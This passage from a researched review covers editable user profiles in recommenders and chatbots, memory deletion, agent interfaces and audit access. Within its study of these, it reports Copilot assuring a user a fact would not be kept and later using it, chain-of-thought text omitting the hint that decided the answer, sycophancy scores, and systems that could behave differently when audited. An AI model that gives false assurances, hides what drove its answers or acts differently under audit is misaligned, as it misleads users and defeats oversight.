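| Topics | Edit asks for more | Edit asks for less |
|---|---|---|
| 19 genres | +0.110 | −0.065 |
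| 75 content warnings | +0.032 | −0.017 |
| All 94 | +0.048 | −0.027 |
| Content warnings, with the answer added to each film's description | +0.121 | −0.172 |

Edits usually moved films in the right direction, but only slightly. In a list of 50 matching and 50 other films, a change of +0.048 moves a matching film up about 2.4 places on average, and a change of −0.027 moves it down about 1.3. Films in which a dog dies moved down by about a twentieth of a place, so someone who asked to avoid them would have noticed no difference.

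The last row suggests that missing information was the cause. Film descriptions rarely mention whether a dog dies, and the language model often had no other source for this. When the researchers added this information, edits asking for less moved films down by more than eight places. A service that lets people write anything they like therefore also needs detailed information about its items.

Another ranking method failed for a different reason. It compares the meaning of the profile with that of each film's description, which is faster than asking a language model for scores. But a sentence about not wanting war films makes the profile more similar to descriptions of war films, so requests for less of a topic produced more of it (+0.047).

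Zhou and colleagues also left out 53 content warnings because the language model often refused to make the edit or misunderstood it, especially when the warning concerned prejudice, graphic imagery or mental health. The method worked worst for people who want to avoid distressing material, who have an unusually good reason to edit their profiles.

### Attaching text to an existing recommender

Companies are unlikely to replace an effective recommender with one that uses text profiles as input. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (Öncel, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a text profile to an existing system. AI models describe each film trailer, clothing photograph or song, and a language model summarises the descriptions of the items a person has used. Another model converts this summary into numbers that resemble the person's embedding in the original recommender. The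 recommender can then score items as usual.

This reduces accuracy somewhat. With EASE, one of the seven recommenders in the main tests, the text version scored 6% lower than the original for films, 16% lower for clothing and 28% lower for music. Using a newer language model to read the profile reduced the losses to 5%, 7% and 16%. The researchers call the results competitive, which is fair for films but overstates how well the text version did for music.

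A language model made all the edits in these tests too. Adding a genre to a profile generally increased that genre's share of the top 20, and removing one reduced it, though the effect was weak for very common genres such as drama. Changing "enjoys horror" to "dislikes horror" worked consistently only after the researchers trained the system on profiles that included dislikes. Without that training, even a clearly worded edit could have little or no effect.

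Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, describe a system that Meta already runs on Instagram and Facebook. It is the source of the topics in Instagram's Your Algorithm feature. CLEAR shows people a list of interests rather than a paragraph, and works in several steps:

1. A language model suggests interests from the person's recent activity.
2. The system looks for past actions that support each suggestion and normally drops those with fewer than three.
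3. The person sees some of the remaining interests and can remove them or type new ones.
4. The system stores these edits separately, so that later guesses cannot overwrite them.
5. It fetches posts that match a new interest, raises their scores and reserves a few top positions for them.

CLEAR stores the supporting actions and gives priority to direct statements, which resembles the design of Kay's Personis. It also counts how often each interest has recently appeared, so that one new topic doesn't take over the feed.

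In one Meta test of the system, 393 users rated 7,261 displayed interests and judged about 88.5% of them accurate. When users rejected an interest, the most common reason (41%) was that they had viewed such content without being interested in it. An accurate profile can still omit many of a person's interests. In an automated evaluation, requiring three supporting actions raised the share of correct interests from 70% to 77% but reduced the share of the person's interests that the profile covered from 46% to 29%.

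Among users who went on to watch more than ten videos, the average user received at least one matching video the same day for 79.6% of the interests they added. In a randomised experiment, turning off all special treatment of new interests lowered a similar measure by 33.5 percentage points, so the ordinary recommender would have matched roughly 46% of the interests anyway. The effect is still substantial, and this is better evidence than simulated edits because real people chose the interests and received the videos.

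People liked 11.6% of the videos that matched their stated interests, compared with 9.9% of other recommendations, but they skipped the matching videos slightly more often and watched them for 10% less time. This may partly reflect a difference between what people want to watch and what holds their attention.

There is less evidence about removing interests. An improved filter made removed topics reappear 11.8% less often than the previous filter, but users can't work out from this relative figure how often a topic they removed will come back.

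### When the text does not determine the ranking

The main risk of a readable profile is that the ranking may not depend on it. A company could write and display a profile based on someone's history, but rank items using an embedding made from the same history. The profile would look accurate because both came from the same behaviour, and people could rate it highly without noticing that editing it did nothing. In the terms used for explanations, such a profile would be unsound because it would not reflect how the system ranks items.

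Partial versions of this already exist. A 2019 system by Balog, Radlinski and a colleague described users' tastes in sentences, but its ranking also used numerical weights that the sentences left out. Öncel and colleagues' system can work from the profile alone or use numbers drawn from a known user's history, and they expect the second option to be more accurate. A service that chose that option for its accuracy could end up with an editable profile that has little influence. Meta's researchers acknowledge that CLEAR does not display everything the recommender has learned, so a person may correct every visible interest and still receive posts for reasons they cannot see.

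A tester cannot tell from reading a profile whether an edit changes the recommendations, and has to compare rankings from an edited and an unedited copy, as with Jane's headlines. Meta's randomised experiments make this comparison for added interests on a working service, but outsiders cannot easily repeat them.

### Feedback buttons on YouTube and TikTok

Before topic lists, people mostly steered feeds with buttons. The best-known outside test of these buttons is Mozilla's *Does this button work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, September 2022), a randomised experiment on YouTube using data from 22,722 volunteers. Ricks and McCrosky counted a recommendation as bad if it resembled a video the person had already rejected. The table shows the share of bad recommendations each option prevented.

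| YouTube option | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Blocking a channel on YouTube worked best, but even that left more than half of the unwanted videos. One person removed from their history a video about a grandmother who ate raw cookie dough, and YouTube was still recommending similar medical stories three months later. In the accompanying survey, many people said they controlled their recommendations by trial and error.

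Similarity is partly a matter of judgement, and the researchers relied on assistants and a machine-learning model to assess it. Volunteers for a project about regrettable recommendations may also have unusual feeds. But the experiment assigned participants at random, and the option whose name most directly expressed the user's wish performed worst. This gives designers reason to doubt that a clear label makes a control effective.

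*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled experiments on TikTok's main feed. "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit signal, but TikTok had placed it where users would not think to look. Once accounts stopped signalling that they disliked a topic, that topic came to dominate many of their feeds again. Tests that compare rankings immediately before and after an edit cannot detect this failure of persistence.

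### Topic lists and written requests

By 2026, several large platforms had begun to let people describe what they want to see. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025, since updated) explains the most developed of these controls, called Your Algorithm. It opens with an AI-generated summary of the person's interests. The person can ask for more or less of a topic or type a new one, and some posts carry a label, such as "From Running", that names the interest behind them. The feature launched for short videos in December 2025 and reached the main feed in June 2026.

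This is a clear improvement on a "Not interested" button by the four checks for scrutability. People can see some of what the system holds about them, change it, and recognise at least some of the posts that result. Tracing a topic to its source is harder, because although CLEAR stores the actions that support each interest, Instagram describes no way for users to see them.

The company also decides which requests users can make. Users can adjust which topics they see, but Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, points out that they cannot ask for more posts from accounts they follow. They also cannot ask for fewer advertisements, according to Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*. Instagram tested more features in June, but Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*, found that they still left out some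 of users' biggest requests.

Other services accept requests in ordinary sentences. Threads users first made requests in public posts addressed to "Dear Algo", and since June they can also make them privately (Ammon News, *Social media's next evolution*, 2026). These requests last one, three or seven days (Сизов, *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж*, 2026, a Ukrainian version of the same overview). A time limit suits someone who wants baseball news during a final, but not someone who wants to stop seeing diet advice for good. In October, Facebook added a chatbot prompt for adding and removing interests (Hutchinson, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, 2026).

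Bluesky instead lets users build and share feeds. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports tens of thousands of these feeds, some with tens of thousands of users. Someone who dislikes one feed can switch to another without correcting a profile, but they may still not know how the new feed ranks posts.

No outside researcher seems to have tested whether the new topic lists and written requests work as well as the platforms suggest. Kaplan and colleagues tested signals such as buttons and viewing time, and the figures for Your Algorithm come from Meta. The available results also cannot show whether Instagram has improved on YouTube's buttons, because Mozilla measured how well people could get rid of unwanted videos, while Meta's clearest results concern adding wanted ones. In a fair test, people would remove a topic, and researchers would count how often it appeared in their feeds over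 several months, compared with similar accounts that had not removed it.

*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes a design that would make such controls easier to check and correct. The settings page would list every instruction a person has written, with buttons beside each one to strengthen or weaken its effect. Someone who asked for less political news and then missed an election could find that instruction and weaken it, instead of writing a second one that might conflict with the first.

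## Memory lists, displayed reasoning and internal-state views in chatbots and agents

A chatbot that remembers its users keeps a user model, and most such chatbots let people see part of it. Many also display reasoning before they answer, and researchers have built dashboards that show the language model's internal state. These displays differ considerably in what people can change and in how accurate they are.

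### How a chatbot remembers

The software around a language model stores text from past conversations and adds some of it to the model's context, which is all the input the model receives before it writes a reply. The model itself does not change when someone talks to it.

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a company post from June 2026, describes how memory has developed in ChatGPT. From April 2024, the model wrote short notes during conversations, called saved memories, for example that the user was travelling to Singapore in July. Users could search the list and delete entries. In April 2025, OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that draws on past chats without the user having to ask ChatGPT to remember something. A stronger version from 2026 can rewrite the Singapore note as a past trip once July is over. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* gives OpenAI's own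 test scores, in which accuracy over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1% in a year; by that measure, outdated memories are still common.

ChatGPT now offers a written summary of what it remembers, and users can highlight a passage to correct it. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, warns that the summary may omit details. A separate feature, Sources, can show which past chat, saved memory, file or email contributed to a reply, though it may not show every factor. These features have mixed results on the four checks for scrutability. Sources helps people trace a reply to stored information, but a summary with gaps is a poorer record than a list of entries.

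### What the lists contained

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 saved memories from ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had obtained their data from OpenAI and donated it. Eighty people took part, of whom 65 had saved memories. The researchers searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget", and found a request for only 84 entries (4%), so ChatGPT had apparently created the other 96% without being asked. A keyword search misses requests in unusual wording, but it would have to miss a great many to overturn the finding that most entries were unrequested.

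The paper describes 84% of the memories as grounded in what the user had said. That figure is the average share of words in an entry that also occurred somewhere in the user's history, which included earlier memories. An entry could share most of its words with a conversation and still get the meaning wrong.

A second, more informative test used a language model to compare each entry with the user's history. The model rated 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One person had asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." That is a reasonable guess, like the one that Jane was interested in Flipper films. Some of the low ratings may be unfair because the model could not see files that users had uploaded.

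OpenAI's documentation stated that ChatGPT would not store sensitive information unless asked, but Dash and colleagues found health information in the saved memories of 35% of participants. This is a rough estimate because a language model labelled the entries, and its labels for categories of personal data matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) later analysed 7,051 entries from a larger group of users, 766 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Its search for requests to save these entries was also more forgiving, covering four languages and allowing for misspellings, but it found no request for 95.36% of them. The two studies agree despite covering quite different populations, which is good evidence about the saved-memories system.

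Their results on health are less convincing because two of the figures contradict each other. They report that 41% of entries disclosed health information, but the same model gave 82% of entries its lowest risk score, which its instructions reserved for text with no personal health data.

Neither study covers the newer system. Zaman and Hoque write that ChatGPT no longer shows individual entries by default and that, as far as they know, its data export no longer includes them. If so, researchers can't use data donation to repeat either study on current memories.

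### What people want from memory controls

Users often misunderstand how chatbot memory works. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China. Some believed that memory lasted only for one conversation. Others thought their chats became part of the model's training data. A third group thought the system summarised conversations and selected what to keep, which is closest to the truth. Many said they did not know. People who hold the first belief may open a new chat to reset the system, but this does not affect memories that carry over between chats.

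Participants in that study wanted to review, edit and delete memories, and to control what the system infers. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) reports similar wishes among people who had discussed disability with chatbots. Six participants favoured separate personas or sessions whose memories do not overlap, and five wanted a visible record of what the assistant stores and where the information in an answer comes from. One described being able to see and delete memories as "a safety net, a safeguard." The interviewer had proposed separate personas, while the wish for a visible record seems to have come more from the participants.

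People sometimes want a chatbot to stop mentioning a memory without deleting it. According to *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), users of AI companions objected when a companion returned to experiences they considered resolved, or brought personal information into an unrelated task. Someone may want a chatbot to know about a bereavement but not mention it when they ask for a recipe. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option suits that wish because it reduces references to a topic but leaves the source in place. It does not suit someone who wants the information deleted, and a hurried user could easily confuse it with deletion.

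Existing memory controls also tend to come too early or too late. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *What should AI forget?* that users can switch memory off for the whole account, choose a temporary chat before they begin, or delete single entries afterwards. A person who realises halfway through a conversation that they have said too much has to find the resulting entry to delete it.

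The researchers collected 179 cases in which people wanted an assistant to forget something, and sorted the information into 15 categories. They built FENCE, a tool in which users choose once which categories to keep out of memory. When information in one of those categories comes up, the assistant can use it in that conversation, but FENCE keeps it from being remembered. The 15 people who compared FENCE with deleting memories afterwards described it as more usable and easier to understand. All of them had previously wanted an assistant to forget something, so they were probably a receptive group.

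### Deleting a fact in the settings

A delete button may remove only one copy of a fact. OpenAI explains that deleting a saved memory does not remove mentions of it from past chats, and that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory created from it. To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete the memory and the chat, along with any copies in the summary, other chats, uploaded files and connected apps.

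*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) describes two cases in which information remained after a user tried to delete it. In Microsoft's Copilot, a user removed a fact from "Saved memories" and also asked the assistant to forget it. Copilot replied that it would not retain the information, but later referred to it because the chat history still contained it. In Google's Gemini, a user deleted individual prompts, but the information survived in the chatbot's own replies. Each case is a single demonstration, so they show that deletion can fail in these ways, but not how often it does.

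Ohrimenko's proposed remedy resembles Kay's practice of storing evidence with its source. The system records which earlier messages the model had in its context when it wrote each reply. If the user deletes a message, the system also deletes every reply written with that message in context, then every reply that drew on those replies, and so on. A chatbot that is given the whole conversation each time would lose everything after the deleted message. Ohrimenko therefore gives the model only the most relevant earlier messages, to shorten the chain of deletions.

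Even this leaves facts that a user's other messages imply. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets into long invented conversations and marked every combination of messages from which a reader could work out each secret. To remove a secret, a system must delete the message that states it and at least one message from each combination. If messages A and B together reveal the secret, and so do B and C, deleting B breaks both combinations, but deleting only A leaves B and C. Three well-chosen deletions would have been enough for the average secret, and five for any of them.

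The researchers first deleted only the message that stated the secret. A language model given all the surviving related messages still identified the secret 85% to 99% of the time, depending on the memory system and model. In the strongest clean-up, a language model chose ten more messages to delete, and the rate fell to between 39% and 76%.

The assistants seemed to have forgotten more than they had. In a system that stored every message word for word, the assistant's own search led to the secret only 8% to 11% of the time after the strongest clean-up, but the stored messages still revealed it in 41% to 46% of cases. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) likewise points out that an assistant that says it does not remember may only be avoiding the answer, so a tester has to examine the memory as well.

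*MemCut* is a severe test because each secret had about eight supporting messages, and the model trying to recover it was given exactly those messages. A passing remark about a dentist's appointment probably has fewer supporting messages.

### Asking an agent to delete

People can also ask for a deletion in conversation, but the results are worse. An agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out tasks through other software, and its memory may be a separate product. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agent memory, tested several memory systems with the same agent. The agent first answered questions about stored facts. The user then asked it to delete one fact and change another, and the researchers repeated the questions. They counted a success only if the agent had known the fact beforehand.

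| Memory system | Score for describing its contents | Deletions that worked | Edits that worked | Could it act on an ordinary request to delete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent text kept in context | 84.0% | 0% | 0.6% | No |
| Mem0 | 80.7% | 0% | 2.4% | Not as connected for the test |
| Letta | 65.9% | 19% | 3.7% | For part of its memory |
| HippoRAG 2 | 81.6% | 0% | 3.7% | No, it needs the exact text |
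| MilaMem | 82.6% | 47% | 3.0% | Yes |

The three zeros reflect a missing delete function rather than failed attempts to delete. Mem0, for instance, can delete a record by its identifier, but the software connecting it to the benchmark did not offer that option. Letta and MilaMem are the fairer test, and both failed on most requests.

The edit scores also need qualifying, because the benchmark changed one fact and then asked about others that depended on it. For example, if a user who has moved from Paris to Berlin asks the agent to update their city, the agent must also stop assuming that they use the gym near their old flat. An answer that mentions both the old and new versions fails. A score of 3% or 4% therefore means that correcting one fact seldom corrects what follows from it, not that agents almost never change the entry itself.

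The obvious way to check an agent's memory is to ask what it remembers about a topic, and the first column of scores shows how well this works. A language model judged whether the answers were complete, gave the source of each memory, and included nothing made up. No system scored above 84%, so an agent's account of its own memory is only a rough guide.

Goel and colleagues conclude that users need pages where they can view and delete memories directly. They did not test such a page in any product, so their failure rates don't measure how well the delete button in ChatGPT's settings works. A different problem with that button is that other copies of the fact may survive.

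Keeping information out of memory worked better than removing it on request, as FENCE's designers would expect. When MilaMem filtered new information through a rule, such as retaining nothing about the user's health, it later recalled at most 15.6% of the prohibited facts. Without the rule, it might have recalled all of them. The filtering also reduced recall of permitted facts from 100% to 84.5%.

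### Displayed reasoning

Many chatbots write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and show users either this text or a summary of it. The text is partly a real record, because the model's earlier steps are part of its input and a written calculation can determine the answer. But the text does not show the numerical processing that selects each word, and training that rewards correct answers does not by itself reward an accurate account of how the model reached them. The text can therefore omit the factor that determined the answer, or justify an answer the model would have given anyway.

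Researchers call displayed reasoning faithful when it matches the process that produced the answer. Faithfulness is much the same as soundness in an explanation. A common way to measure it is to ask a model the same question twice, adding a hint the second time, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning would mention the hint.

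Miles Turpin and colleagues reported in 2023 that misleading cues of this kind lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points, and that the models' explanations almost never mentioned them. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

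These models are well out of date, and the rates for current chatbots may be very different. A hint is also unusually easy for a model to use without writing anything down. Scott Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that models were much worse at keeping unwanted reasoning out of the text when a task was hard enough to require written steps. Models are therefore more likely to omit the deciding factor when it is simple, such as the user's stated opinion, than when the answer depends on a long calculation.

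*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people who saw correct reasoning from a system trusted it more, felt more confident in their decisions and were more willing to take its advice. But their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the answer, and less on the quality of the reasoning. This fits the dropout experiment, where people spent less time on advice that matched their own view.

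Displayed reasoning is most useful as work to check. A reader can redo a sum or look up a date, and it helps to find a mistake whether or not the text reflects how the system reached its answer. Careful reading can't reveal a hint that the text leaves out. Users usually can't edit the steps, though Karny and colleagues cite an experiment in which an editable diagram of the reasoning increased people's sense of control and made them more aware of its assumptions.

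### Reading a model's internal state

A probe is a simple classifier that detects information in a model's internal processing rather than in its text. As the model reads a conversation, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. To train a probe, researchers collect activations from many conversations in which they already know some attribute, such as whether the user is an adult or a child. The probe learns a weight for each number to predict that attribute.

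Suppose there were only two activations, 0.8 and 0.4, with weights of 2 and −1. The weighted sum would be 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.4 = 1.2. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^−1.2), turns this into a 77% probability that the user is an adult. Real probes work the same way with thousands of activations.

An accurate probe shows that the model's activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. To find out, researchers shift the activations towards "child" or "adult" and see whether the replies change.

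In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues built TalkTuner, a chatbot dashboard that displayed the model's assumptions about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, as inferred from its activations. Users could change any of these values, which altered the activations and therefore the replies. The 19 people who tried it appreciated seeing the assumptions, felt more in control, and found that the display helped them notice biased answers.

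This user model had formed during training without anyone designing it, and no memory list would have shown it. TalkTuner did well on three of the four checks because people could see an assumption, change it and look for the effect, but it did not show which of their words had led to the assumption.

### A display of changing behaviour

Karny and colleagues applied a related method to the chatbot's own behaviour, which can drift during a long conversation. They chose six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. For each trait they told a model, Llama 3.1 8B, to behave in opposite ways, such as sycophantically and honestly, and subtracted the average activations of one set of replies from those of the other. The result is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far the current state lies along it:

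score = (activations · direction) / (length of direction)²

The dot means multiplying corresponding numbers and adding the results, as in the probe. The system takes the reading at the end of the user's message, before the model replies. When another model wrote instructions for different levels of each trait, the scores tracked those levels closely.

In the main experiment, 246 people had two ten-minute conversations with a chatbot and rated its traits after each. No one saw a display during the first conversation. During the second, one group again saw none, another saw a chart based only on the chatbot's initial instructions, and a third saw a chart that changed after every message, with a graph of each trait over time and a label for the biggest change.

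People who saw either chart gave ratings about a third of a standard deviation closer to the conversation's average scores than people who saw no chart. Ratings from people who saw the changing chart were closer than those from people who saw the fixed one, by a similar margin. Only people without a chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot.

These results are less impressive than they appear, because the researchers judged participants' ratings against the same scores that the chart displayed. A participant who believed the chart would do well even if the chart were wrong. Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to combine readings from a whole conversation. This is true of the changing chart, but the readings could still be wrong.

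One participant saw a fixed chart that showed slight empathy, but found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated it accordingly. The hidden scores had fallen sharply, so they matched what the participant noticed. Another participant ignored the changing chart, read the replies and called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic". The chatbot's empathy score was negative on every turn, and the researchers count this judgement as the largest possible error on that trait, though they admit that the replies read as supportive. It is hard to see why someone seeking advice on making friends should prefer the score to the replies, unless the score predicts something that the person will later care about. A better test would check whether the chart alerts people to bad replies that independent readers can recognise.

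Users could not adjust the traits directly, although they could do this with the assumptions in TalkTuner. Both displays also need access to activations, which companies do not normally give chatbot users.

### Plans, action logs and stop buttons

Agents revive the dispute between Shneiderman and Maes in a more practical form. Someone who lets an agent book a trip or tidy an inbox has delegated the details, as Maes recommended, but still needs to see what the agent is doing and be able to stop it before it does damage. Nielsen's older heuristics of visible status and user control cover both needs.

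*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 systems and identifies six interface features that regulators could require.

| Feature | What the user can see or do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Visible thoughts, plans and actions | Follow each step as it happens or afterwards | Too much detail overwhelms people; too little hides problems |
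| Interruption and takeover | Pause the agent or do a step themselves | The agent may be halfway through an action |
| Watch mode | Supervise the agent on sensitive sites, such as a bank's | People may stop paying attention |
| Custom rules | Specify which actions need approval | A rule may be vague or ambiguous |
| Editable memory | Correct or delete what the agent has inferred | Companies can bury the page in menus |
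| Sandbox status | See that the agent is working in an isolated space | Many systems do not show whether the isolation is holding |

Feng and colleagues did not test these features with users. They argue that companies already have commercial reasons to offer some of them, such as visible plans, so regulators should start with the ones companies neglect, such as a display of the sandbox's condition.

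The first row combines displays that deserve different amounts of trust. An agent's stated reasons are displayed reasoning and may be unfaithful. The agent may also later depart from its stated plan. An action log can be more reliable if the software that carries out the actions writes it, because an entry then records that a payment went through or a file was deleted, regardless of what the agent says. *HEAMS* keeps such a log of every memory operation for its researchers. A user who had asked for a deletion would learn more from that log than from an assurance such as Copilot's.

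Stopping an agent is also difficult because it can leave a task half finished. If a user pauses an agent after it has paid for a flight but before it has booked the hotel, the trip is only partly arranged. Direct manipulation relies on undo, which an agent that sends emails or spends money cannot always offer. A good interface would show which steps the agent has completed and which of them the user can still reverse.

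In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju had 248 people work with an agent that wrote a plan for everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card, then carried it out step by step in a simulation. They varied how much people took part in each stage. The agent worked well when it had a good plan and people stepped in where necessary during execution. But people readily trusted a bad plan if it seemed plausible, which is a risk of showing them the plan in advance.

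An agent's plan raises the familiar problem of persuasion because it can sound sensible before there is any result to compare it with. People have more to check once the agent has filled in the details. A good time to ask the traveller to confirm is just before the agent pays, as with the spoken booking service that confused Oakland with Auckland.

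## Audit access for researchers, regulators and user groups

A traveller can check an agent's booking because the dates and price are on the screen, but some faults can't be detected from one person's case. Suppose a bank's model gives points for years of unbroken employment, and women who repay reliably have more career breaks than men who do. The bank refuses a woman a loan and tells her, truthfully, that she lost 12 points because of her employment history. Nothing in the explanation looks wrong. Someone would have to compare many men and women who repay equally well to detect the unequal treatment.

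A reason missing from an explanation is just as hard to see. If an advertiser targets people who are behind on their bills, an explanation that mentions only their age can still seem plausible to the reader. To find such faults, auditors need results from many people, control over the inputs, or a view of how the system works. Audit access means that outsiders may use data, queries, documents or model internals for this purpose.

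### Routes of access

| Route | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | Whether changing one detail of a user changes the output | How real users fare |
| Data donated by users | What real people received | What non-volunteers received, and usually the cause |
| Platform data opened by law | How content spreads across a whole service | Whatever the platform leaves out |
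| Queries to a model | How it treats inputs that differ in one respect | Why, and most rare failures |
| Internals and documents | The mechanism, the training data, what the developer knew | How people use the system in practice |

Researchers create test accounts, called sock puppets, that differ in one respect, such as stated gender, and compare what each receives. These invented users have no real history, though, and the results also depend on which version of the software is tested. Kaplan and colleagues designed their TikTok experiments for the mobile app because earlier audits had mainly studied the web version. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and that their findings were valid only for a short time.

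Donated data comes from real people, as in the study of ChatGPT's saved memories and Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) used both donated data and automated accounts, and found that the degree of personalisation varied between users. A few test accounts could easily miss this variation. But volunteers may not be typical users, and unless researchers assign them to conditions at random, as Mozilla did, it is hard to say why two people's feeds differ.

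An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) adapts a method that economists use on human employers. The auditor submits the same job application several times, changing only the details that suggest the applicant's race or gender, and compares the ratings. This tests directly for unequal treatment and requires no knowledge of how the model works.

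*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, which yields evidence about the particular system under audit and carries fewer risks than stronger access. The paper's claim that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice is too strong. A company could make its system respond differently to an auditor's queries, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. It may also update the model a week after the audit, with no intent to deceive.

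*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them query a system and see its outputs. White-box access lets them inspect a model's weights and activations, calculate which change to an input would affect the output most, and retrain the model to see what it can be made to do. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

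The case for white-box access is strongest for rare failures. If a model misbehaves on one input in 100,000, an auditor who sends 10,000 random queries has about a 10% chance of seeing it happen (1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000). White-box access improves those odds because it lets the auditor calculate where to look. Developers worry about leaks, and Casper and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the risk, such as letting auditors run their analyses while the weights stay on the developer's computers.

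How much access an auditor needs depends on the fault they are looking for. Queries are often enough to reveal unequal treatment. Checking whether an explanation gives the real reason is harder, and most outsiders who have managed it did so by controlling the inputs.

### Testing what platforms tell their users

*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta et al., 2014) presents AdFisher, a tool that uses simulated users to test Google's ad settings page. AdFisher starts many fresh browsers and randomly assigns them to groups. One group might visit certain websites while the other does not. AdFisher collects the ads each browser receives and trains a classifier to predict a browser's group from its ads. If the classifier predicts well for browsers it was not trained on, the visits probably changed the ads.

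To check whether a difference between groups could be due to luck, the tool shuffles the group labels and measures how often the shuffled data shows a difference at least as large. In an invented example, ten browsers form two groups of five, and every browser in the first group receives more ads for clinics than any browser in the second. There are 252 ways to choose five browsers out of ten, so a random shuffle would give the first group's label to the five browsers with the most clinic ads once in 252 times, or about 0.4%.

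Datta and colleagues had some browsers visit websites about substance abuse. Those browsers then received different ads, including many for a rehabilitation centre, but the settings page showed nothing that explained the change. However, removing an interest from the page did change the ads. By the four checks for scrutability, users had a working control but an incomplete view of what the system held about them.

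The researchers also set the gender on the settings page to male or female. An ad for a career service promoting executive jobs above $200,000 appeared 1,852 times in the "male" browsers and 318 times in the "female" ones. A woman could not have discovered this difference from her own ads. The researchers could not establish the cause, which might have been Google's algorithm, the advertiser's choices or other advertisers' bids. Datta and colleagues did not claim that the pattern was widespread, and they called for an investigation by people who could see more of the advertising system.

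In 2018 Athanasios Andreou and colleagues tested Facebook's ad explanations by buying ads aimed at volunteers, so they knew which attributes they had targeted. A browser extension collected the explanations the volunteers saw. These were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. Facebook revealed at most one of the attributes the advertiser had chosen beyond basics such as age and location, and it tended to pick the most common one.

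Suppose an advertiser targets people who own a smartphone, which covers 90% of users, and who have trouble paying their debts, which covers 3%. An explanation that mentions only the smartphone is accurate, but it omits the debt criterion, which excludes far more users. Andreou and colleagues pointed out that an advertiser could add a common attribute to hide a sensitive one. They also found that Facebook's page listing its data about a user left out attributes it had obtained from data brokers.

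TikTok's "why this video" feature had a worse problem: some of its explanations were unsound. In 2024 Sepehr Mousavi and colleagues ran automated accounts whose every action they had scripted, then read the reasons TikTok gave for its recommendations. Most were generic, and some referred to things the accounts had never done, such as commenting on similar videos. A person who never comments might notice the error, but few people could be sure they had not liked a similar video last month.

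These tests are between two and twelve years old, and the companies have changed their products since. They are good evidence of how explanations can fail, but not of how often they fail now. Outside tests from 2025 and 2026, such as Kaplan and colleagues' work on TikTok, have focused more on feedback controls and the data researchers can obtain. Someone could test Instagram's "From Running" labels as Mousavi's team tested TikTok's, using accounts that have shown no interest in running.

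### What the Digital Services Act opens up

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit at least once a year (Article 37) and give researchers access to data (Article 40). Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines in August 2026, so these duties now apply to a chatbot.

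The audits have been weak so far. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) report in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* that auditors have mostly checked only procedures. X, formerly Twitter, received the only critical report of the first round and then switched auditors. Checking procedures is a poor test of an explanation, because an auditor can confirm that a platform's terms list the main criteria behind its feed, as Article 27 requires, without finding out whether the feed uses them.

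Article 40 covers both public and internal platform data. Since 2023, researchers have been able to ask a platform directly for data that is publicly accessible on its service. For internal data, they apply through a national regulator under detailed rules that the Commission adopted in July 2025. The application portal opened that October. These applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data.

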